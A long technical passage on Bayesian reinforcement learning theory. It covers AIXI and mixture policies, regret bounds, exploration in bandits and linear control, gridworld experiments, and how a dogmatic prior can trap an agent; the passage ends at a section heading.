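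Another policy could play Safe at the first step and wait until the second to look. It would earn 8.6 in A, 8.6 in B and 10 in the new environment, which still beats always playing Safe. To prevent this, we can add an environment that gives no reward at the first step and then 1 per step if the second action is Safe, and continue until each of the ten steps has its own environment. Any rival policy must depart from Safe at some step, and it then earns less than always playing Safe in the environment that tests that step. With these twelve environments in the class, always playing Safe is Pareto optimal.

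Leike and Hutter call these additions "buddy environments", and their proof constructs one for any policy π and any supposed rival. If the rival earns strictly more in some environment, there must be a history that both policies could produce and after which they choose different actions. The buddy environment replays the percepts of a shortest such history whatever the agent does. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. π earns more in this environment, so the rival does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

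A program for the buddy environment needs to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the argument to policies that randomise. For these policies, the buddy environment rewards an action that π is more likely to take than the rival is.

Leaving such contrived environments out of the class does not easily avoid the result. A buddy environment is only a small partially observable Markov decision process, meaning one with a finite number of states that the agent sees only in part, so the result also holds for much smaller classes, as Leike and Hutter note. Hutter's theorem remains true in all of these classes, but it no longer distinguishes the mixture policy from any other.

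The balanced version does distinguish it, because each buddy environment counts only in proportion to its weight. Suppose A and B have weights of 0.49 each and the Safe policy's ten buddy environments share the remaining 0.02 equally. Always playing Safe then averages 5.99, and looking first averages at least 8.82.

Given the objection, the mixture policy is therefore guaranteed to be optimal only on average under the chosen weights. Leike proves that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when its value in the mixture is the highest possible, so balanced Pareto optimality adds nothing to the definition of the mixture policy. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence uses the same average as its score. AIXI has the highest score by construction, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper bound of that measure.

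Having the top average score is a weaker distinction than it may seem. Leike and Hutter show that when the agent discounts later rewards, a policy that copies AIXI's actions from a table for the first k steps and then repeats one arbitrary action can score arbitrarily close to the top, if k is large enough, because later steps hardly count. The score also depends on the choice of weights, and they show that an agent with the top score under one universal prior can score close to the bottom under another.

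### A bound on regret in each environment

A policy can do well on average over the class and still do very badly in the environment it actually faces. A guarantee that limits the regret in each environment separately is more useful, and Hutter derives one by comparing the mixture policy with another policy that does tolerably well in every environment.

Let D be the average regret of this reference policy, that is, the sum of w(ν) · R(reference, ν) over the class. For the true environment μ,

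w(μ) · R(mixture policy, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · R(mixture policy, ν) ≤ D

The first inequality holds because regret is never negative, so one term of the sum can't exceed the whole sum. The second holds because no policy has a smaller average regret than the mixture policy. Dividing by the weight gives

R(mixture policy, μ) ≤ D / w(μ)

The agent doesn't need to know the reference policy or be able to compute it. If a good all-round policy exists, the mixture policy is within a constant factor of it in every environment, and the factor is one over that environment's weight.

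For example, suppose the game of Left and Right lasts m steps, with weight 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B. The policy of looking first has a regret of 1 in both environments, so D = 1. The mixture policy's regret is then at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in A and at most 20 in B, however long the game lasts.

The agent always plays Left if m is below 20, by the threshold of 1 − 1/m given earlier. If it is in B, it then misses every reward.

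| Length of game | Mixture policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in B per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Left throughout | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 19 | Left throughout | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 21 | Look first | 1 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 100 | Look first | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | Look first | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

At exactly 20 steps the two policies tie. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of Left, its regret in B is 20, so no smaller bound holds in general.

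The weight enters this bound as 1/w, whereas a forecaster's extra log loss is at most log(1/w). For a weight of 0.05, 1/w is 20 but the logarithm is only 4.3 bits. A forecaster that gives the true model a small weight still sees data, and each surprise raises that weight. The agent in the nineteen-step game gets no such correction because it expects to lose too much by gathering the evidence. With a weight of one in a million on B, an agent would accept losing all 999,999 steps there to avoid the loss from a single look.

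### When the average regret vanishes

The last column of the table falls towards zero as the game gets longer. A policy is self-optimising for a class if its average reward per step approaches that of the informed policy in this way in every environment of the class. Hutter's main theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the mixture policy is too.

When the class is finite, this follows from the bound. If the reference policy's regret per step goes to zero in each of finitely many environments, then so does the weighted average D/m. The mixture policy's regret per step is at most D/m divided by the fixed number w(μ), so it goes to zero too.

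An infinite class complicates the argument because the reference policy may take longer and longer to learn as one goes down the list of environments. Hutter handles this by separating out a finite group of environments that holds 99% of the weight. The others can add at most 0.01 to the average regret per step, since no policy can lose more than 1 per step. Within the finite group, the average eventually falls below 0.01 as well, so the total is at most 0.02. The same argument works for any smaller number in place of 0.01, so the average regret goes to zero.

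The theorem assumes nothing else about the class. The environments may depend on the whole history, and they needn't resemble one another. The mixture policy can be self-optimising only if the class admits some self-optimising policy, and by the theorem this condition is also sufficient. The class of all computable environments fails it, so the theorem does not cover AIXI in its full generality.

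If the reference policy's regret after m steps is at most f(m) in every environment, the mixture policy's regret is at most f(m)/w(μ), which grows at the same rate. For example, in a class of 100 equally weighted environments where some policy's regret is always below √m, the mixture policy's regret is below 100√m. This bound is useless for a lifetime of 10,000 steps, because a policy could lose every reward and still satisfy it. For a lifetime of 100 million steps, it limits the average loss to 0.01 per step.

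Hutter admits it is unattractive that the theorem compares agents with different lifetimes rather than describing one agent that improves as it gets older. The agent with 19 steps to live and the agent with 21 follow different plans from the first move. Hutter warns that replacing the fixed lifetime with a moving horizon, such as planning up to step k² when the agent is at step k, can produce very poor behaviour.

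### Ergodic Markov decision processes

The theorem is useful only if one can find classes in which some policy is self-optimising. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. The observations in a Markov decision process are called states, and Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. No action can then permanently close off part of the environment. A set of rooms with ordinary doors meets this condition, unless one of the rooms locks behind whoever enters. Many authors use a stricter definition, which requires every policy to visit all the states. Even the rooms with ordinary doors fail that requirement, because an agent could stay in one room forever.

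Hutter's reference policy is the estimate-based policy described earlier, which plans with the frequencies it observed during a random phase. If the random phase takes k of the m steps, it lowers the average reward per step over the whole lifetime by at most k/m. The observed frequencies then have an error proportional to 1/√k, and the loss per step from planning with them is of the same order. A longer random phase increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are about equal when k is about m^(2/3), which makes each about m^(−1/3). For a lifetime of a million steps, that is 10,000 random steps and two losses of order 0.01 each.

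The constant factors multiplying these figures can be enormous. Hutter's sketch relies on random actions eventually producing the right sequence to reach each state. With 10 states, 4 actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the guaranteed chance of reaching a given state within nine steps is only (0.1/4)⁹, or about 4 in 10¹⁵. Most environments are far easier to explore than this minimum suggests, and Hutter did not try to optimise the policy because any self-optimising policy is enough for the proof.

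The mixture policy is therefore self-optimising for every finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes. If the class is finite, the policy's regret per step shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3). A countably infinite class has no such common rate, because each process has its own constant and these constants may be unbounded.

Better reference policies give better rates. Leike reports that Peter Auer and colleagues proved in 2009 that the regret of one learning algorithm after t steps is at most of order d · S · √(A · t), up to logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With this algorithm as the reference, the bound D/w implies that the mixture policy's regret per step in a finite class shrinks roughly like m^(−1/2). The mixture policy does not need to change,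 because the reference policy appears only in the proof.

Hutter lists several special cases, such as bandit problems. In a two-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses one of two levers to pull, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. A countable class can contain all pairs of rational probabilities, which come arbitrarily close to any other pair, though it can't contain every possible pair. Hutter also states that under mild conditions most of the results carry over to continuous families, where an integral replaces the weighted sum. Self-optimising policies also exist for some environments that are not Markov decision processes, including certain repeated games and some partially observable processes.

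A mixture of Markov decision processes is generally not a Markov decision process, because its next state depends on the current weights and hence on the whole history. The mixture policy may therefore act differently on two visits to the same state, while the informed policy always acts the same way there. For example, the mixture policy may try a lever early on because the result would be informative, then avoid it later because it has learned enough.

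The proof for this class also limits the argument for mixture policies, because it relies on an estimate-based policy already being self-optimising. Both policies therefore earn the same per step in the long run. The mixture policy still has the advantage that its average regret over a lifetime of any given length is never larger than the estimate-based policy's.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

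Hutter describes a single agent that improves with age by giving it an endless life and discounting its rewards. The reward at step i is multiplied by a factor γᵢ, and the sum of these factors is finite. At each step, he divides the value of the remaining rewards by the sum of the remaining factors. The result is a weighted average of future rewards, so it doesn't shrink merely because time has passed.

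The theorem applies when there are reference policies, one for each step, whose value from the current history onward approaches the best attainable in every environment of the class. The value of the mixture policy then approaches the best attainable in the true environment with probability one.

The proof uses the same bound as before, but with the current weight w(μ | h) in place of the prior weight. The bound is useful only if the true environment's current weight doesn't sink towards zero. By Bayes' rule, the prior weight divided by the current weight equals ξ(h)/μ(h). When μ generates the percepts, the expected value of this ratio after the next percept is never higher than its present value. A theorem of Joseph Doob then implies that the ratio converges to a finite number, so the weight stays above some positive level. The chance that the weight ever falls below a hundredth of its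 starting value is at most one in a hundred.

The discount factors matter a great deal. Suppose the game of Left and Right goes on forever, with the rewards still hidden and weights of 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B. Looking at step k gives up the reward of that step. Waiting until the next step gives up, on average, 5% of the reward at step k, plus all of the reward at step k + 1. The agent therefore looks as soon as the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ exceeds 0.95.

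With discount factors of 1/k², the ratio rises towards 1 and passes 0.95 at step 39, when the agent looks. If the agent is in B, it has earned nothing until then and plays perfectly from then on. With geometric discounting, where each factor is a fixed multiple γ of the one before, the ratio is constant. At γ = 0.9 the agent never looks, so if it is in B, it plays Left forever and earns nothing. At γ = 0.99 it looks immediately, but it would never look if its weight on A were 0.995.

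For ergodic Markov decision processes, Hutter therefore requires that γₖ₊₁/γₖ approach 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. With factors of 1/k², an agent at step k must look about 99k steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining discount weight, or about 99,000 steps at step 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the figure is about 460 at every step. An agent that spends the next 100 steps exploring could then lose up to 63% of the remaining value, no matter when it explores. Under 1/k², it could lose up to 9% at step 1,000 and 0.1% at step 100,000.

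The theorem requires the reference policies to do well from the histories that the mixture policy produces, not merely from their own. Leike explains this requirement and says that the theorem has been a source of great confusion on this point. The endless game with γ = 0.9 doesn't meet the requirement, so it isn't a counterexample, even though a policy that looks at step 1 plays perfectly ever after in both environments. In the mixture policy's history, the agent has never looked, so any policy that takes over from there has to give up a step to find out which environment it is in. With γ = 0.9, that step is always worth a tenth of the remaining value.

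In the ergodic case, the reference policies meet this requirement because each one discards all earlier observations and explores from scratch at whatever step it takes over. This works because it can still reach every state, and because the reward lost to exploring becomes a vanishing share of the reward still available as the horizon grows.

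## When acting on an estimate does as well, and when it does not

In an ergodic Markov decision process, an agent that explores at random for a while and then acts on its estimates gets as much reward per step in the long run as the mixture policy. But in the game of Left and Right, an agent that acts on its estimate may get no reward. Theorists have calculated how much reward an agent loses by acting on estimates in some important families of environments, and the loss ranges from almost nothing to a fixed share of every later reward.

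### Four policies based on the same weights

The mixture policy, the policy for the most likely environment and posterior sampling all use the same weights. A fourth policy uses them to average the environments' parameters, such as payoffs, and plans for the single environment with those average values. Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, distinguishes this policy from the mixture policy and notes that the averaged environment may not belong to the class. For example, averaging A and B gives an environment outside the class, in which Left and Right each have a payoff of 0.5 at every step.

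| Policy in the ten-step game | Play at equal weights | Average reward at equal weights | Average reward with weight 0.7 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy | Look, then the paying side | 9 | 9 |
| Averaged parameters | Safe throughout | 6 | 7 |
| Likeliest environment | One side throughout | 5 | 7 |
| Posterior sampling | A randomly drawn side | 5 | 5.8 |

Only the mixture policy ever looks. With equal weights, it would still look if looking took three unrewarded steps instead of one, because it would earn 7, compared with at most 6 without looking. If looking took four unrewarded steps, the two options would be equally good. The other policies would not give up any reward for the same observation.

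The mixture policy needs no separate instruction to explore, because its planner accounts for future changes in the weights. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, point out that a planner which ignores these changes produces a greedy policy. The designer then has to add exploration ad hoc, for example by making the policy act at random in a small share of steps.

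### How a greedy policy gets stuck in a bandit

In a bandit problem, the agent sees only the payoff of the lever it pulls. Suppose one lever pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A greedy agent pulls each lever once, then always pulls the one with the higher average payoff so far.

With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better lever fails on its first pull and the worse one pays. The better lever's observed frequency is then 0. The worse lever's frequency can fall with later failures, but it can never reach 0 because its first pull paid. The agent therefore never pulls the better lever again and loses 0.2 per pull on average. Over a million pulls, its expected regret is at least 0.16 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 32,000.

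Laplace's correction made the same estimate safe for forecasting, but here it only makes the agent less likely to get stuck on the worse lever. If the better lever fails on its first pull and the worse lever pays on its first, their corrected estimates are 1/3 and 2/3. The worse lever pays 40% of the time, so there is then a 44% chance that its estimate never falls to 1/3 and the agent never returns to the better lever. Overall, the agent gets stuck this way with a probability of at least 0.07. With a uniform prior, Laplace's estimate is also the average payoff probability under the current weights, so the averaged-parameters policy can get stuck too.

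### Why the mixture policy may also stop exploring

The mixture policy can also abandon a better lever if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, which the agent considers equally likely. The agent's discount factor is 0.9. It starts with the uncertain lever because that lever has the same expected reward as the other and also provides information. Each success multiplies the odds that the lever's probability is 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four.

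Once failures outnumber successes by two, the weight on the good kind is 1/17. Another pull would then earn about 0.24 on average, 0.26 less than the sure lever. At best, that pull would reveal which kind the lever is. With probability 1/17, the agent would learn that the lever is good and earn 0.3 more on every later pull. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later pulls count as much as nine present ones, so the expected gain is at most 9 × 0.3/17, or 0.16. This is less than the 0.26 the agent would lose by pulling, so it switches to the sure lever. Because the sure lever provides no information about the other one, the weights never change again and the agent never switches back.

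If the uncertain lever is good, the chance that its failures ever outnumber its successes by two is (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16, so the agent abandons the better lever forever in at least one case in sixteen. A more patient agent does so less often. By the same calculation, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 may stop sooner but must stop by the time failures lead by four, which happens in one case in 256.

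Economists call this incomplete learning. It is not an error by the agent's own measure, which is expected discounted reward under its prior. When the agent has seen two more failures than successes, the lever is the bad kind at least fifteen times in sixteen, and an agent that kept testing it would earn less on average. Someone who cares about undiscounted reward over a long life would want more exploration, but they would be objecting to the discount factor. If the lifetime is known and long enough, and rewards are not discounted, Hutter's theorem applies to this bandit and the mixture policy's regret per pull goes to zero.

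### Posterior sampling in bandits

Posterior sampling does not get stuck in this way. The agent draws a possible payoff for each lever from its current weights and pulls the lever with the highest draw, so it pulls each lever with the probability that it is the best. A lever that failed on its first pull will therefore be pulled again eventually.

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that the regret of this policy grows only logarithmically. With two levers whose average payoffs differ by Δ, the expected regret after T pulls is at most of order

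ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³

For the levers above, Δ is 0.2, and at a million pulls the expression comes to 194. The bound leaves out a constant factor, but even with a large one it would stay well below the greedy policy's 32,000. *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) then showed that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, which had been an open question since 1933. When Δ is tiny, the expression becomes too large to be useful. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gives a bound for this case, of order √(N · T · ln T) for N levers, which doesn't depend on the differences between them.

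All of these results compare posterior sampling with the informed policy, which knows the best lever from the start. They do not show how much an agent with the same prior could gain by planning better. Sellke and Valiant (2026) answer this for the number of mistakes, meaning pulls of any lever other than the best one. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, they prove that posterior sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, including the one that plans perfectly to minimise them. Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two levers. Sellke and Valiant credit the general proof to an early version of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model.

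The factor of two appears even in a single pull. Suppose the agent gives one lever a 90% chance of being the best and the other 10%. If it pulls the likelier lever, it makes a mistake with probability 0.10. If it uses posterior sampling, it pulls each lever with the probability that the lever is best, so it makes a mistake with probability 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. As the agent approaches certainty, the ratio of the second probability to the first approaches two, so no smaller factor could hold in general.

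Showing that a rival policy can't do better still by deliberately making a few early mistakes to learn faster is harder. The proof works one pull at a time. With n + 1 pulls left, every policy's expected number of mistakes is at least the sum of two quantities. The first is half of posterior sampling's chance of a mistake on the present pull. The second is the expected number of mistakes the best policy would make in n pulls if it had first seen, without using a pull, one result from a lever chosen by posterior sampling. Repeating this for each remaining pull gives the factor of two for the whole game. The result also holds under discounting, where later mistakes count for less.

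The theorem requires the levers to be independent under the prior, so that a result from one gives no information about the others. The levers in the game of Left and Right are not independent, because Left pays exactly when Right doesn't, and Look provides information about both. At equal weights, posterior sampling picks the wrong side in half of the steps on average, which makes fifty mistakes in a hundred steps. A policy that looks first makes one mistake, however long the game is. The theorem also doesn't limit lost reward, because pulling a lever that pays 0.59 instead of 0.60 counts as one mistake, the same as pulling one that pays nothing.

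### Linear control with quadratic cost

Engineers have long designed controllers by the estimate-based approach, under the name of certainty equivalence. The standard test case is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state x might be a room's deviation from its target temperature and the input u the heating or cooling:

next x = a · x + b · u + random disturbance

cost per step = x² + u²

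In general, x and u are lists of numbers and a and b are matrices. The controller is given the cost formula but not a and b. If it had them, the best policy would be u = −k · x, where k is a fixed gain that it could calculate from a and b.

For example, let a and b both be 1 and let the disturbance have variance 1. The best gain is then 0.618, and the average cost is 1.618 per step. A controller that overestimates b by 5% calculates a slightly lower gain, and its cost is 0.035% above the minimum. The excess is 0.14% for a 10% overestimate and 0.54% for a 20% overestimate, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the excess cost.

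Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that this holds in general. If the estimates of a and b are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². A small error in the model causes an error of the same order in the gain, and the extra cost is proportional to the square of the gain error because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. With N samples, ε is typically of order 1/√N, so the extra cost is of order 1/N. They prove a similar result for controllers that see only a noisy measurement of part of the state.

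A quadratic loss is better than the linear bound that Sarah Dean and colleagues had proved for their robust controller, which allows for errors in the model. But the robust controller tolerates larger errors, while the estimate-based controller may fail to keep the system stable if ε is too large. In the example above, a controller that got the sign of b wrong would push the state away from zero, and the state would grow by 62% per step. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate, and that certainty equivalence is better once the uncertainty is small. No single threshold for ε works for every system, because a system whose inputs have almost no effect is arbitrarily close to one that can't be controlled.

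A controller that has to learn while it operates faces a further problem, because it may not learn anything new by following its own policy. If u is always exactly −k · x, the next state is (a − b · k) · x plus the disturbance, so the data reveal only the combination a − b · k. With k = 0.618, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 behaves just like one with a = 1.309 and b = 1.5, although the best gain for the latter is 0.683. The remedy is to add random noise to the input. More noise makes the estimates more accurate but is itself a cost at every step. If the noise has variance s, Mania and colleagues show that the regret after T steps is roughly

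1/s + T · s

The first term is the loss from errors in the estimate, and the second is the loss from the noise. They are equal when s = 1/√T, and the regret is then of order √T. Over a million steps, the variance is 0.001 and each term is about 1,000, so the average loss is about 0.002 per step, up to a constant factor. If the loss from estimation errors were proportional to ε instead of ε², setting the two terms equal would give a regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 per term.

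One might hope that a cleverer policy could do better than √T. Some theorists had conjectured that logarithmic regret was possible, because the cost function is so smoothly curved. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that it isn't. For any policy and nearly any system, there is a similar system on which the policy's regret is at least of order

√(d_u² · d_x · T)

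up to logarithmic factors, where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x is the number of state variables. The proof uses pairs of systems like the one above, which look the same to a controller that follows the best gain for one of them. To tell them apart, a policy has to deviate from this gain, and the deviation costs reward. This applies to every policy, so even the mixture policy cannot have a better worst-case rate.

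Simchowitz and Foster also prove that certainty equivalence with added noise attains this rate on every system that can be stabilised, as long as the controller keeps updating its estimates. With one input and 100 state variables, their regret bound is about 100 times lower than that of Mania and colleagues. Such a system has 10,100 unknown parameters. The controller learns 10,000 dimensions of these quickly from the natural disturbances alone, and needs the added noise only for the remaining 100. But the proven constants are very pessimistic. In the example with a = b = 1, their general bound on the extra cost is about 6,700 times the squared error, while the actual extra cost for a small error in b is about 0.2 times the squared error.

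### Mixture, MDL and posterior-sampling agents in gridworlds

The theorems on linear control and bandits rely on the special structure of those problems. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared the policies by experiment in a setting with less structure. Their agents moved through a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, starting in the top left corner. An agent lost 1 point for moving onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent there. The dispenser looked like an empty tile, and the agents could see only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall.

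The agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was, so their class contained one environment for each possible location, at most 100. The mixture agent and the posterior-sampling agent started with equal weights on these environments. The agents could not plan exactly, so they estimated the value of each action by simulating 600 random futures of six steps each, with a discount factor of 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over 50 runs.

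The posterior-sampling agent did much worse than the mixture agent, and its scores varied more, even though it has a better theoretical guarantee in the long run. When it draws a location for the dispenser, the best policy for that environment is to go to the tile and wait, so the agent stays there for a whole planning horizon before it draws again. This wastes time, because each step without a payout cuts the odds that the dispenser is there to a quarter of what they were, and six such steps cut them to 1/4,096 of their starting value. The mixture agent keeps moving, because each visit without a payout shifts weight to the tiles it hasn't visited. The posterior-sampling agent also had trouble whenever it drew a location more than six steps away, because its planner did not search that far ahead and so found no benefit in moving towards it.

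Part of this gap came from how computation was limited. Planning with a mixture takes time in proportion to the number of environments in it. With 600 simulations, a six-step horizon, five actions and 100 environments, the worst case is about 1.8 million operations per move, compared with 18,000 for a single environment. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per move and a ten-step horizon, the posterior-sampling agent's score was closer to the mixture agent's but still lower.

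The MDL agent picks the simplest environment that fits the data and acts on it until the data rule it out. In a version of the maze where the dispenser always paid, it clearly outperformed the mixture agent. But the two agents had different priors. All the environments were equally complex, so Aslanides and colleagues had the MDL agent rank them by position in the grid, row by row from the top, which made it check the tiles near its starting point first. The mixture agent gave all tiles equal weight and often went deep into the maze before searching the nearby tiles.

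This result is weak evidence for estimate-based policies in general. If the dispenser is equally likely to be on any tile, no policy has a higher value on average than the exact mixture policy with equal weights. The MDL agent's advantage must therefore come from where the dispensers were, from the mixture agent's approximate planning, or from the difference between average score and discounted value. The planning seems a likely cause, because Aslanides and colleagues also found that the mixture agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one only 75% of the time, although a reliable dispenser is easier to identify. They explain that the agent ruled out locations so quickly that its short simulations rarely reached any that remained.

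The mixture agent can also stop exploring too early. In a 20 × 20 maze with several dispensers and an unknown layout, it found a mediocre dispenser and stayed there without discovering a better one. Aslanides and Everitt (2018), in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*, attribute this kind of failure to the short planning horizon, which makes the agent undervalue further exploration. An agent with this horizon behaves much like the impatient agent in the bandit, even if its discount factor is close to one.

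### Smoothness, the price of information and computing time

The examples differ in how reward depends on the estimate. A small error in a linear controller's estimate changes its action slightly, and the resulting loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. With two levers, an error doesn't reduce reward unless it reverses their order. If the levers give rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent that estimates the better one at 0.41 still chooses it, but an agent that estimates it at 0.39 loses 0.2 on every pull. An estimate-based policy is therefore safest where the loss is smooth, or where the best action is so much better than the others that no plausible error would make another look better.

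Whether acting on an estimate does as well also depends on how far the agent must depart from its usual behaviour to get information. In linear control, a little random noise is enough because every small deviation from the usual input is informative. Simchowitz and Foster note that adding noise can take exponentially long in general Markov decision processes. Consider a corridor of 30 rooms with a reward at the end. Each room has two doors, one leading to the next room and one leading back to the start. An agent that has never seen the reward has no reason to prefer either door, and if it chooses at random, it needs about two billion choices on average to reach the end. An agent that plans its exploration, remembering which doors lead back and trying the others, returns to the start at most 30 times.

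Such planning takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation of the mixture policy considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, point out that the number of these sequences grows exponentially. In the small maze, five actions and sixteen possible wall patterns give about 260 billion sequences for only six steps, without counting the different rewards. With shallow planning, the policy loses much of its advantage. Poland and Hutter had agents that planned at most eight steps ahead play simple repeated games with actual losses between 0 and 4. To make the mixture agent explore at this depth, they had it consider an imaginary loss of −16 (a large gain) possible for any outcome it hadn't yet tried.

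Bandits are an exception. When the levers are independent and the discount factor is constant, a theorem John Gittins published in 1979 reduces the mixture policy to a separate calculation for each lever. This calculation gives the lever's index, the sure payment per pull that the agent would consider just as good as the option of continuing with that lever. Always pulling the lever with the highest index is optimal, so the agent never has to plan over combinations of levers.

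Elsewhere, a compromise may provide part of the benefit. Dimitrakakis tested one on the Chain task, a standard exploration problem in which the agent can take a small reward near the start or go on to a larger one at the far end. His agent draws several environments according to their current weights, looks for a single policy that does well on average across them, and follows it for a while before drawing again. If the agent draws only one environment each time, the method is posterior sampling.

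| Policy on the Chain task | Average total reward over 1,000 steps | Range of the middle 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | 3,287 | 2,518 to 3,842 |
| One draw (posterior sampling) | 3,166 | 2,748 to 3,582 |
| 8 draws | 3,358 | 2,932 to 3,800 |
| 16 draws | 3,376 | 2,946 to 3,830 |

These are averages over 10,000 runs. The averaged-parameters policy often got stuck with the smaller reward, so its worst results were low. Posterior sampling rarely got stuck, but it explored too much and had the lowest total. It did better than the averaged-parameters policy when Dimitrakakis discounted later rewards. With eight or more draws, the agent explored less, yet got stuck in fewer than 1% of runs. This agent plans without accounting for how the weights will change, so it assigns no value to information and would never choose Look. It improves on posterior sampling only because it averages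 over several whole environments before choosing a policy.

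## How the choice of prior can defeat the mixture policy

The agents in the gridworlds began with sensible weights, such as equal weights on every tile that might hold the dispenser. Less sensible weights do little harm to a forecaster, but they can make an agent that acts lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. The forecaster's extra log loss is at most log(1/w), where w is its prior weight on the true environment. For the agent, Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, however poor, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy earns a little reward.

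### Why a forecaster recovers and an agent may not

The weights of a universal mixture depend on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program length. Suppose machine U′ can run any program written for machine U once it has read a compiler of c bits. An environment's shortest program is then at most c bits longer on U′ than on U, so its weight is at most 2^c times smaller. Switching from U to U′ therefore weakens a forecaster's guarantee by at most c bits, by the log(1/w) bound. Theorists call such a result an invariance theorem because the choice of machine changes the guarantee only by a constant.

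A forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it believes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that as the mixture agent acts, the future reward it expects from its own policy converges to the true value. This convergence doesn't extend to actions it never takes. If the agent wrongly believes an untried action is ruinous, it avoids the action, and nothing it sees afterwards can correct the belief. The dogmatic prior relies on this, and its existence means AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

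### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, a computable policy π that the agent is to follow, and a small threshold ε. Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that π would not have taken, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior gives half of the weight to ν and a little to the ordinary mixture:

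ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Every computable environment still has some weight through ξ, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. (The two weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows.)

Now suppose that the agent has followed π so far. Since ν and ξ give its history the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged:

w(ν | h) = ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

The agent can go on like this for a million steps and ν will have exactly the weight it had after the first step. Let values run from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for the maximum reward at every future step. The agent's two options are then worth

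following π: V(π, ξ) from the current history onward

deviating: at most 0 · 1/(1 + ε) + 1 · ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε

So whenever the ordinary mixture expects π to earn more than ε, following π is the only optimal action.

For example, let π be the policy of always pulling the left of two levers, and let ε be 0.01. Suppose the left lever pays 1 with probability 0.3, while the right lever pays 1 every time. The agent soon learns to expect about 0.3 per pull from the left lever. It gives hell a weight of 0.99, so even if it were otherwise certain that the right lever always pays, it would value a switch at no more than 0.0099. It therefore pulls the left lever forever and loses an average of 0.7 per pull. The agent could decide to try the right lever only if the left lever paid less than about one time in a hundred, because it would then have so little to lose.

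The same prior is harmless when used for forecasting. While the agent follows π, ξ′ assigns each history 0.505 times the probability that ξ does, so its extra log loss never reaches 1 bit. For histories with other actions, the extra loss is at most 7.6 bits. Hutter's bound of D/w on the mixture policy's regret doesn't help the agent either, because it requires a reference policy that does tolerably well across the class. No policy does so here, since trying the right lever loses everything in ν and never trying it loses 0.7 per pull in the true environment.

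Leike and Hutter draw several consequences. With a small enough ε, AIXI's value comes arbitrarily close to π's in every environment, even an uncomputable one, because discounting makes rewards after the first k steps negligible. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. AIXI can get stuck on any lever with a positive average payoff, or in any rewarding loop of a Markov decision process. It can even fail at prediction when its actions are its predictions. If π predicts only every third bit correctly and each correct prediction gives a reward of 1, a dogmatic AIXI averages 1/3 per step, while random guessing averages 1/2.

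An agent that looks only one step ahead escapes in this last case. When π is about to make a mistake that the agent can foresee, following π earns nothing at that step, so the agent loses nothing by deviating, even if that leads to hell. The agent is also safe if its class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and its effective horizon keeps growing, because hell is not ergodic and Hutter's earlier theorem then applies. Leike notes that if the horizon is bounded, a similar prior can lock the agent in even with an ergodic class, because a long enough stretch without reward is as bad for the agent as an endless one.

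### Other bad priors, and scores that depend on the machine

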